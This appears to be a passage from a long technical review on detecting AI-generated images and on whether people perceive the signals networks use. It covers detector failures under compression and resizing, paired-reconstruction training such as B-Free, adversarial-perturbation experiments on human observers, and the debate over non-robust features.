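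In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested detectors of generated faces on unfamiliar generators, datasets and kinds of processing. They concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for real use.

A detector can also have high average precision and still classify poorly in practice, because it has to use a fixed threshold. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, set the threshold on ProGAN pictures and measured accuracy. On StyleGAN, the detector's average precision was above 98%, but its accuracy was only 69.2%. The table shows its accuracy on photographs and generated pictures separately, in percent.

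| Generator | Photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN (a GAN) | 98.6 | 62.9 |
| GauGAN (a GAN) | 99.4 | 59.1 |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1 | 4.7 |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6 | 3.1 |
| DALL-E mini (not a diffusion model) | 99.6 | 4.9 |

The detector classified almost every diffusion picture as a photograph. Ojha and colleagues explain that it had learned to recognise ProGAN's trace and put everything else in the "real" class, which they call a sink. Its training did not require it to learn what photographs have in common. In the detector's layer before the output, ProGAN pictures formed one tight cluster, while ProGAN's training photographs, diffusion pictures and other photographs were mixed together in a second.

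They suggest that the trace is the repeating pattern they found in the average spectra of some GANs but not in those of diffusion models. This part of the explanation is doubtful. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had found relatively few such patterns in ProGAN's images, so the detector probably learned something less obvious. Corvi and colleagues also found that latent diffusion models can leave regular peaks. The sink explanation needs only that the ProGAN and diffusion traces differ.

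A better threshold helps but doesn't solve the problem. When Ojha and colleagues used the best threshold for each test set, the detector's average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 76.3%, but its accuracy on latent diffusion images was still only about 63%.

"Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models" uses CLIP's image encoder without training it further. It records the encoder's output for the ProGAN pictures and their matching photographs, then gives a new picture the label of the stored picture whose output is most similar. This method's accuracy averaged up to 84.3% over all test sets, and was 82% to 84% on the diffusion models and DALL-E mini. Training the whole encoder on the same pictures instead lowered the average to 60.6%, so the gain came from keeping the weights fixed.

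The gain disappeared in a later test. A version with fixed CLIP features was right on 48.4% of pictures for FLUX, a 2024 generator, and 47.3% for DALL-E 3, both slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Resizing, compression and sharing

People rarely see a generated picture exactly as the generator produced it, because platforms shrink and recompress uploads, and users crop them or take screenshots. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024), Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues tested detectors on images before and after random JPEG compression, blurring, resizing and colour changes.

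One detector was a 50-layer ResNet from *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, trained on photographs and latent diffusion pictures. Another, AEROBLADE, needs no training. It compresses and rebuilds a picture with the autoencoders of several latent diffusion models, and flags the picture as generated if any of them rebuilds it very closely. The table gives the percentage of pictures each detector labelled correctly.

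| Test pictures | Trained ResNet, before | Trained ResNet, after | AEROBLADE, before | AEROBLADE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.96 | 98.40 | 96.58 | 96.85 |
| Stable Diffusion | 99.73 | 77.78 | 74.50 | 28.10 |
| Midjourney | 96.90 | 50.45 | 99.50 | 61.80 |
| Kandinsky | 99.92 | 59.23 | 99.26 | 27.60 |
| Playground | 82.13 | 24.27 | 14.87 | 3.17 |
| Latent consistency model | 99.60 | 58.31 | 99.96 | 4.60 |

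Processing the images barely changed how the detector classified photographs, but it made the detector classify many generated images as real. This would happen if "real" were a sink class, meaning that the detector labels an image real whenever it finds no trace of generation, whether the trace was damaged or never there.

Repeated sharing also makes detectors less accurate. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) collected 1,400 real and generated images that had gone viral, including several copies of each found online. Accuracy dropped within a day of the first post, and most existing detectors then stayed below 70% for the rest of the 100 days studied.

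Some sensitivity to resizing comes from the training data. The trained ResNet in the table learned from generated pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and from photographs that were often much larger. During training, a random crop from each picture was resized to 256 pixels. A crop from a generated picture could only stay the same size or grow, while a 500-pixel crop from a photograph shrank by about half. The network could therefore learn to treat signs of shrinking as evidence that a picture was a photograph.

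Sundara Rajan and colleagues confirmed this by resizing 500 photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images, all originally 512 pixels wide. The detector's scores for generated images fell sharply with even slight shrinking, and it misclassified more photographs as they were enlarged.

### Training sets that differ in format and size

File format can mislead a detector in the same way. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six common detection datasets and found that in all six, most photographs came from JPEG files, while the generated pictures were saved as PNG, a lossless format. The paper also studied GenImage, a large dataset whose photographs come from ImageNet. Most of those photographs are JPEG files of quality 96 with sides of about 450 pixels, while the generated pictures come in four fixed sizes, from 128 to 1,024 pixels.

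Detectors trained on GenImage, all 50-layer ResNets, more often labelled generated pictures as photographs once the pictures were compressed, even at quality 95. The loss of the generators' traces can't fully explain this, because compression had the same effect on photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney pictures correctly labelled 80.5% of these photographs when they were saved as PNG files, 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60.

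Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors with every picture, real or generated, at JPEG quality 96. The table shows average accuracy in percent over all pairs of training and test generators.

| Quality of the compressed test pictures | Original training set | All training pictures at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 |

The original detectors performed close to chance. The corrected detectors did better but were still weak under strong compression, so the format difference explains only part of the drop in performance.

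To remove the size difference as well, the team kept only photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels and trained on the three generators that produce 512-pixel pictures. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for the ResNet and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer called Swin-T. The largest gain for any pair of generators was 41 points.

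Some scores fell, including those of detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, which lost about 7 points on Wukong. Both generators make 512-pixel images, so the original test had overstated how well detectors generalised between them. Correcting the format alone had improved accuracy on new generators only slightly, so most of the 11-point gain came with the size correction. However, the team also balanced the object classes and changed how it cropped the test images, so size may not account for all of that gain.

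The same kind of confound may explain a failure of the neighbouring-pixel detector of Tan and colleagues, which had generalised well in their own tests. It averaged 42.7% on ten newer test sets used by Guillaro and colleagues, and scored 0.6% on DALL-E 3, where it labelled nearly every photograph as generated and nearly every generated image as a photograph. The photographs in the DALL-E 3 test had no JPEG compression, unlike most of those in the detector's training set. A detector that associates compression with photographs would label them as generated.

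### Pairing each photograph with its own reconstruction

Matching file types and sizes removes the differences that researchers know about. Pairing removes many more at once. Sundara Rajan and colleagues passed each of 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model and used the output as the generated picture. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of photographs, $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder, the generated set is

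$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, D(E(x)) : x \in \mathcal{R} \,\}$$

Each reconstruction has the same content, size and shape as its photograph, so the main difference between them is the trace the decoder leaves. Images the model generates from scratch pass through the same decoder, so a detector of this trace should also recognise them. Making reconstructions for the training set also takes about a tenth of the computation needed to generate images from scratch, because it skips the many denoising steps.

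In the better of two versions, each training batch contained a photograph together with its reconstruction, cropped in the same way. It detected 99.5% of unprocessed Playground pictures, compared with 82.1% for the ResNet trained without pairs. After processing, it detected 76.4% of them, compared with 24.3%. For Midjourney the figures after processing were 72.4% and 50.5%. It also needed less data. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 reconstructions, it caught 80.4% of generated pictures at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, compared with 46.5% for unpaired training. (This test included processed pictures, but no resized ones.)

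The content of the training pictures mattered surprisingly little. The team trained another detector on abstract images drawn by short graphics programs, paired with their reconstructions. Although this training included no photographs, the detector correctly classified 98.6% of unprocessed Midjourney pictures as generated, but only 85% of photographs as real.

Pairing still fails when the reconstruction doesn't copy some property of the photograph. Some training photographs contained traces of WebP, another compressed format, and the autoencoder did not reproduce them. The detector therefore learned to associate WebP traces with photographs, and saving generated pictures as WebP files sharply lowered its scores for them. The decoder's trace can also differ between generators. FLUX stores 16 numbers at each position of its compressed grid, while most Stable Diffusion versions store 4. The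 paired detector caught only 25.9% of FLUX pictures, and the unpaired one caught 3.2%.

Guillaro and colleagues extended the idea in a detector called B-Free. They regenerated each of 51,517 photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1, including the denoising steps, so that the training pictures also carried traces of those steps. They also made versions in which the model replaced an object, and in some of these they pasted the original background back so that only part of the picture was generated. They fine-tuned a version of DINOv2 on the result, using large crops and no resizing.

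The table compares ways of making the generated training images, with results averaged over ten test sets that include images from recent generators and social media. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random generated image higher than a random photograph. Balanced accuracy uses a fixed threshold. Both are given as percentages.

| Generated training pictures | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
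|---|---|---|
| New pictures made from descriptions of the photographs | 93.5 | 61.9 |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 94.6 | 80.7 |
| Reconstructions with denoising steps | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| Autoencoder reconstructions and replaced objects | 95.5 | 83.9 |
| Reconstructions with denoising steps and replaced objects | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| The same, with more kinds of replacement, added noise, rescaling and other changes | 99.3 | 96.4 |

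Training on reconstructions instead of pictures generated from descriptions raised balanced accuracy by 19 points but AUC by only 1. The detector trained on pictures generated from descriptions already ranked most pictures correctly, so pairing pictures with their reconstructions mainly made the fixed threshold work on unfamiliar pictures. The denoising steps added little by themselves but a lot when combined with replaced objects.

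The full method also reached 92.3% on FLUX, so a detector trained on one generator can sometimes handle a quite different one. It stayed at about 92% on the viral images long after they were first posted. Fifteen existing detectors averaged between 42.7% and 75.6% on the ten test sets, and Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues' detector scored 50.0%.

Part of B-Free's lead comes from its training data. RINE, an older detector built on CLIP, went from 65.0% to 83.2% when Guillaro and colleagues retrained it on their images. But they also compared their training recipes on the same ten test sets, which biases the results in favour of the recipe that scored best. On three other collections, B-Free averaged 90.4%.

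These results also show that the advice to keep a pretrained network fixed doesn't always hold. Trained on B-Free's images, DINOv2 scored 68.5% when only the final layer was trained and 95.2% when the whole network was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the whole network seems to do harm mainly when the training set contains an easy cue that doesn't carry over to other images.

Guillaro and colleagues expect their detector to fail on future generators that work completely differently, and they had not yet studied deliberate attacks on it. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a related weakness it calls artifact bias, in which a detector trained on reconstructions focuses on the traces of the reconstruction process. The paper adds training images restored by SRGAN, a GAN that sharpens them, to make the traces more varied.

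### Benchmarks of images found in the wild

Detectors now score very well on some older benchmarks. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on ProGAN images and matching photographs averaged 97.3% accuracy on the benchmark that Ojha and colleagues introduced. Benchmarks of images collected from social media are harder, but many contain images that were easy to find. WildRF, for example, collects its generated images from Reddit, X and Facebook through hashtags such as #midjourney and #aigenerated (*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, 2026). People who use such tags are usually showing off a generator and have no reason to hide its use.

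Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *WildAIGC-Bench* by following news events and false claims. They collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, found mostly through news outlets, fact-checkers and social media posts, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers checked the evidence that each of the 600 images was generated or edited, such as an admission by its creator or the original photograph. The team did not use detectors to choose the images.

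The evaluation covered ten visual detectors, six multimodal language models specialised in image forensics, and eight general-purpose models that accept images. The table shows some of the results in percent. The older benchmarks are eight collections that contain both photographs and generated pictures.

| System | Balanced accuracy, older benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, WildAIGC-Bench | Generated or edited images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
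|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 86.9 | 66.6 | 36.3 | 3.1 |
| OmniAID | 91.0 | 62.5 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| PE-518 | 95.0 | 60.6 | 22.8 | 1.7 |
| PGC | 76.2 | 50.5 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| UniGenDet (forensic model) | 77.3 | 67.7 | 45.0 | 9.6 |
| Kimi K3 (general-purpose) | | 77.1 | 57.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general-purpose) | | 79.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

All ten visual detectors did worse on the newer benchmark than on the eight older ones, and they caught only 27.6% of its generated or edited images on average. Their AUC also fell by 7 to 45 points, so a better threshold would not fully restore their performance. PE-518's drop is partly due to its high starting score. Yu and colleagues built it as a baseline and trained it partly on WildRF, one of the older benchmarks.

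The benchmark doesn't separate the causes of failure, because the generator is often unknown and the images have passed through unknown processing. It also counts edited and AI-enhanced photographs as generated, though some of the detectors were trained only on fully generated images. Many of the photographs come from credited or archival pages and many of the generated images from social media posts, so the two classes may differ in compression and size. A difference in compression would lower the scores of any detector that associates compression with photographs.

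The general-purpose models did best, but partly by using other evidence, such as watermarks, accompanying text and knowledge of events. For 126 of the generated images, Yu and colleagues had both the post as it appeared online and a crop of the picture alone. Cropping raised the share that visual detectors caught by 5 percentage points on average and lowered it by 12.8 points for general-purpose models. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the claim, the share that general-purpose models caught fell by 44.8 points. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on the circulated images, which would inflate their scores.

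Visual detectors and Gemini 3.8 Flash miss different images. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 generated images that all ten visual detectors missed, while B-Free caught 79 that Gemini missed. Flagging a picture when either of two systems flags it often failed to help, because it also adds their false alarms.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. The team had the original photographs for 20 edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions as real. In one pair, someone had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems accepted the original and rejected the edit in that pair. Most pixels in such a picture can still come from a camera, so a detector that judges the whole image has very little generated content to find.

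## Whether people can see what the models use

Researchers often call a signal imperceptible after looking at a few example pictures themselves. Several teams have instead tested people, and found that very small changes to a picture can slightly sway their judgement and that people often ignore patterns they can see clearly.

### Adversarial pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

A perturbation made for one network often fools another, so it might also fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Each person saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns, and pressed a button for one of two classes, such as "cat" or "dog". People make few mistakes with unlimited viewing time, so the short exposure made any effect of the perturbation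 easier to measure.

Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool one outside the group. Each perturbation could change a pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255, four times the usual limit of 8. The team chose a limit large enough for people to notice the change on the screen but small enough to keep the object recognisable. The experiment therefore tests whether people and networks make similar mistakes, and provides little evidence about invisible signals.

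As a control, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. Flipping keeps the perturbation's strength and general texture but breaks its alignment with the object. On two networks outside the group of ten, the unflipped perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

The effect on people was much smaller. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on pictures with adversarial perturbations than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate with adversarial perturbations than with flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across all the classes in this experiment, the average error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbations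 than with the flipped ones. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether strong perturbations cause errors just by making pictures harder to read. They included pictures for which both answers were wrong. For example, they perturbed an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups of classes, which a general loss of quality wouldn't explain. These perturbations were slightly stronger, at 40 levels.

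Some of the extra errors may still come from perturbations that cover important parts of the object. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people look at the cat and dog images for as long as they wanted, the error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the control.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

In the later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. Both versions show the same object, so the object gives no reason to prefer either. The experiments used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, and the table shows how far their choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted.

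| The two versions | Question | Points above the 50% expected from guessing | What else might explain the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to be more or less cat-like to networks | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 | One version may look sharper |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", against the same perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 | One version may look more distorted |
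| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 5 to 7 | People may not know what the question means |

The last experiment is the most convincing because people answered the two questions differently for the same two pictures. If they were responding only to sharpness or distortion, they would have chosen the same version each time. But the question is strange when the photograph shows something like an omelette, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

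The effect was reliable even at 2 levels, but tiny. In the last experiment, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time at that strength, while a network that the team had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The two-point difference from chance is detectable only because people made so many choices, about 9,300 at 2 levels if the trials were split evenly between the four strengths. With that many choices, random guessing would rarely differ from 50% by more than one point.

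People made few errors when they had to name the object in a single picture, even at 16 levels, so these results don't mean that they saw a cat in the omelette. The experiments also don't establish that people were unaware of the changes. In a separate check, the adversarial pictures looked more distorted than those with mirrored perturbations, although Veerabadran and colleagues found that distortion did not explain people's choices.

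Edges may be part of what people respond to. In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations made with vision transformers to ones made with convolutional networks, and preferred the transformers' versions by 10 to 13 points. Those versions contained more edges and tended to follow the outlines in the photograph. People's preference also increased with the difference in edge strength, but the correlation was only 0.16, so most of the variation has some other source.

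The method used to make the perturbations probably favoured signals that both people and networks use. The team attacked several networks at once and required the perturbation to keep working when the picture was rotated, shrunk or moved. Perturbations that exploit one network's quirks, like those Nakkiran built, would not meet these requirements. The 52% is therefore poor evidence about how people respond to an ordinary attack on a single network.

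### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can guess the label that a network gave to a strange picture. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and 3D objects with misleading textures.

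In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random one for 48 abstract patterns, and 98% of them picked the network's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuition is a better guide to a network's mistakes than researchers had assumed.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the share of people who beat chance is a misleading measure. With 48 labels to choose from, a person who guesses at random matches the network on one of the 48 pictures on average. Anyone who matched it on at least two pictures counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one, so 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The table compares the original measure with the average percentage of pictures on which people chose the network's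 label.

| Pictures and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, two labels | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static, eight pictures to choose from | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Misleadingly textured 3D objects, two labels | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

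Agreement is above chance in every row, so the original finding holds, but agreement is far from general. Nobody in the experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures. Agreement also came mostly from a minority of pictures, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like one.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. For one abstract pattern, a fluorescent orange curve that a network labels "volcano", they offered the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all contain a similar curve. Over ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With randomly chosen alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels and was more than 99% confident in its label.

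The researchers picked the hard alternatives by eye to be confusable, so low scores partly result from that choice. Other experiments avoid this problem. People matched the network only at chance level on static pictures that the team made itself from two ImageNet networks. Pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way were no easier for people than pictures made for one network.

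The two teams disagree about how to interpret people's failures. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the picture of a panda that a network calls a "gibbon", but attributed this to the limits of the eye and the screen. That perturbation is often too small to change any pixel on a monitor, in which case a person cannot see it. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the limits of eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or pose, which anybody can see. Both points are right, but they apply to different perturbations.

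### The band of frequencies people use

Filtering experiments delete part of a picture's spectrum, whereas masking experiments keep the whole spectrum and add noise to one frequency band at a time. If a person recognises objects mainly from one band, noise in that band should ruin recognition, while the same amount of noise in another band should do little harm.

Subramanian and colleagues gave 14 people recruited online the same noise test as their networks, with no time limit, and fitted the same kind of bell curve to the results. If the curve has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ octaves, its width at half its height is

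$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

The human curve was 1.00 octave wide ($\sigma \approx 0.42$) and falls to a sixteenth of its peak at twice or half the best frequency. The narrowest network curve, from a vision transformer, was 2.30 octaves wide and would still be at 59% of its peak at those frequencies.

People's sensitivity typically peaked between 28 and 56 cycles per image. On the screen described in the first section, a 224-pixel picture is about 2.9 degrees wide, so this band would be roughly 10 to 19 cycles per degree. The average person can resolve up to 47 cycles per degree at full contrast, so people seem to recognise objects from detail much coarser than the finest they can see. The exact conversion is uncertain because the participants used their own screens at home.

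The team was surprised that the band was about as narrow as those found in earlier experiments with letters and simple striped patterns, because photographs contain objects of many sizes. But the estimate is coarse. The seven noise bands were an octave apart, so a curve one octave wide is well above zero at only one or two of them. The fit also set sensitivity to zero for any band in which even the strongest noise used left accuracy above 50%.

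Masking also cannot separate frequencies that people don't use from frequencies that they can hardly see. Fine noise may leave recognition intact because it is too faint to see, in which case the result would not show whether people could use fine detail in the picture. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results in people, so the one-octave band found with masking may not apply to recognition in general.

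High-pass pictures look nearly blank until someone raises the contrast, which makes the outlines visible without adding information or changing any frequency. A network can amplify the faint detail with its weights, which helps explain how networks trained on such pictures can recognise many ImageNet classes.

### Age, sex and race in medical images

Medical images provide a harder test, because networks can predict facts about a patient that doctors don't usually look for in them. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye. According to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), the networks predicted the patient's sex, age, smoking status, body mass index, blood pressure and a measure of long-term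 blood sugar.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied whether AI can recognize a patient's race from medical images in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* notes that networks have predicted race accurately from chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms, and calls this surprising because racial categories are imprecise.

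Accurate prediction shows that an image contains a signal, but not what the signal is. Filtering could narrow down the frequencies that carry it, though many structures share the same frequencies. If physicians fail at the same task, they have not learned to read the signal, but it may still be visible. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with coloured static, people chose better on the last of eight trials than on the first. A doctor who has never tried to read sex from a retinal photograph might also improve with practice.

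*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. Cardiologists don't routinely estimate a patient's age from a scan, but they know that the heart's structure changes with age and differs between the sexes, so the networks probably used anatomy that people can measure.

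The ultrasound networks predicted race less accurately, and these predictions did not generalize well to other institutions. Standard heart measurements also barely differ between racial groups. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that were more common in one racial group than another in the hospitals' data. This is a shortcut by the usual definition, because it fails when the mix of patients changes.

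The ultrasound result doesn't explain the predictions from X-rays, because the two techniques record different things. But it suggests investigating those predictions by checking whether they still work at another hospital and whether they disappear when patients are matched on other characteristics.

A more direct way to identify a signal is to isolate a visible structure and test it alone. The 2024 retinal study describes a network that predicted better when given only the blood vessels extracted from the photograph. Its AUC was still only 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, so the vessels carried only a little information.

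### Traces of cameras and files

Networks can also learn how a picture was taken and saved. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces of JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and camera settings in image encoders. These traces can predict a label because people photograph different subjects in different ways. Pictures of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether such links make networks learn the traces, the team assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how often the class's pictures used it. As the link grew stronger, 50-layer ResNets became better at identifying JPEG settings, and also resizing and the make of camera, neither of which was linked to the classes. Their classification accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same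 link. Training with colour changes, blur and greyscale pictures made networks less sensitive to the traces and raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. The networks most sensitive to the traces were also better at detecting generated images, though far from reliable. Stojnić and colleagues call the traces largely invisible to the human eye, which is plausible for mild compression, but heavy JPEG compression leaves visible blocks.

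### Unseen, unused and undescribed signals

The clearest cases of signals that people cannot see have physical causes. Screens do not display perturbations smaller than one brightness level, and stripes finer than the eye can resolve merge into grey. Mild compression traces and faint upsampling patterns are probably also invisible under normal viewing, although enlarging the picture or raising its contrast can reveal many of them. A perturbation of two brightness levels is a borderline case because it can slightly influence people's choices without changing what they say the picture shows.

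People can see many other signals but don't use them. They can see the orange curve that a network classifies as a volcano, but they don't consider it enough to identify one. They can see an object's texture but still identify the object by its shape. Cardiologists have described signs of age in the heart, but they have little reason to use them when the patient's date of birth is on file. Calling such signals imperceptible confuses what people can see with what they find useful.

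Researchers infer the remaining signals only from a network's accuracy. The fixed-target experiments show that faint patterns in CIFAR-10 photographs predict their classes, and Mouton and colleagues found similar patterns in medical images, but nobody has identified most of them. Some may be faint parts of visible structures, as Springer and colleagues argue, and others may be traces of the camera, the file or the hospital. Tests of human vision cannot settle which, because researchers must isolate a signal before they can show it to people.

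## Shortcut or legitimate signal

Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake for networks to use signals that people ignore, cannot see or cannot identify. The MIT team that ran the relabelling experiments argued that it is a mistake only by a human standard. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, commenting on that work in 2019, argued that such signals are superficial and fail when the data change. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that some of them may be artifacts, by-products of how an instrument or a program processes an image, and that nobody yet knows which ones to trust.

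### A human standard

Ilyas and colleagues wrote that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Their argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards a network only for labelling pictures correctly.
2. Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the labels of new pictures.
3. A network has no reason to prefer ears to such a pattern if both predict the label equally well.
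4. A small perturbation can reverse the pattern but not the ears, so the network changes its answer and a person does not.
5. People call the new answer an error because they consider the two pictures the same, and that is a human notion of similarity.

Anyone who wants networks to ignore such patterns therefore has to build the human preference into training, for instance through adversarial training.

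The fixed-target experiment is good evidence that the patterns exist. The claim that a network has no preference among equally predictive features is weaker, because Hermann and colleagues found that networks favour whichever feature is stronger in the input. But a preference for stronger signals is different from the human preference for features like ears, so the conclusion still holds.

A more serious objection is that the labels already reflect the human standard. A CIFAR-10 photograph is labeled "dog" because people looked at it and saw a dog. If they can't tell the photograph from its perturbed copy, they would call both "dog", so a network that calls the copy a cat is wrong by the standard that supplied its training labels. The objection applies only where labels record what people see. A biopsy can settle whether tissue is cancerous, and a company's records can settle whether its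 generator made a picture. In those tasks, a signal that people can't see may be what the user needs.

*Doppelgangers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) defines the human standard mathematically, in terms of what a perceiver can tell apart in a given context. Under this definition, most classifiers are vulnerable to inputs that the perceiver cannot tell apart. Classifiers without this weakness exist whenever the classification problem is well defined, but they may be very rare. The standard is therefore coherent, though ordinary training may seldom produce a network that meets it.

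Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't recognise, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Many explanations are maps of the gradient, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. Some methods tidy these maps until they highlight recognisable parts of the picture, but Ilyas and colleagues object that this hides features the network uses.

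In the Gaussian model from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", pictures can vary along a bold direction with variance 1 and a faint one with variance 0.01. If the two classes have means of ±1 along the bold direction and ±0.1 along the faint one, the ordinary classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. A map of these weights highlights the faint direction, although the classes differ ten times less along it. After adversarial training with $1/\lambda = 0.1$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty on the size of the perturbation, the weights are 0.84 and 0.73. The map becomes easier to read because the classifier has changed, and the angle between its weights and the true difference between the classes has fallen from 79 to 35 degrees.

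This conclusion holds for maps that point at visible parts of a picture, but people can also understand features they cannot see. For example, nobody sees a spectral peak at one eighth of a cycle per pixel in a generated image, but the explanation that a decoder left it there when enlarging its grid eightfold is faithful and easy to follow. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds that an explanation can be precise, accurate and well connected to other theory even when people have no intuitive grasp of it. Most non-robust features remain unexplained because nobody has identified them.

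### Superficial statistics

Gilmer and Hendrycks saw the MIT result as an instance of a principle that researchers who study distribution shift had already accepted. Networks learn any statistic that helps on data like their training data, including superficial ones that people don't use. When the data change, the statistic may stop predicting the label, and the network fails. On this view, adversarial examples are the worst case of this kind of failure.

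Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that adversarial training replaces one set of superficial statistics with another. Their evidence came from Yin and colleagues, who found that networks reached 50% accuracy on high-pass ImageNet pictures that look almost blank, and that adversarial training made networks worse at recognising objects in fog. Gilmer and Hendrycks urged researchers to build harder and more varied tests instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations.

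Engstrom and colleagues agreed that bounded perturbations are a small part of what a network should withstand, and they welcomed the high-pass result as another case of learning from data that look meaningless to people. But they said their own subject was the mismatch between networks and people. They added that most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would lose, not as a sign of useful features. The two sides accept much the same facts, including that a pattern can predict the label in new photographs from the same source and still be useless in fog.

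This position is weak because "superficial" means little without a list of the changes that matter. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024; journal version 2026) studied how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious, meaning that a model shouldn't use it. They point out that researchers rarely specify which datasets they have in mind, although no correlation holds in every possible dataset. For example, even ears don't help a model recognize a dog that faces away from the camera.

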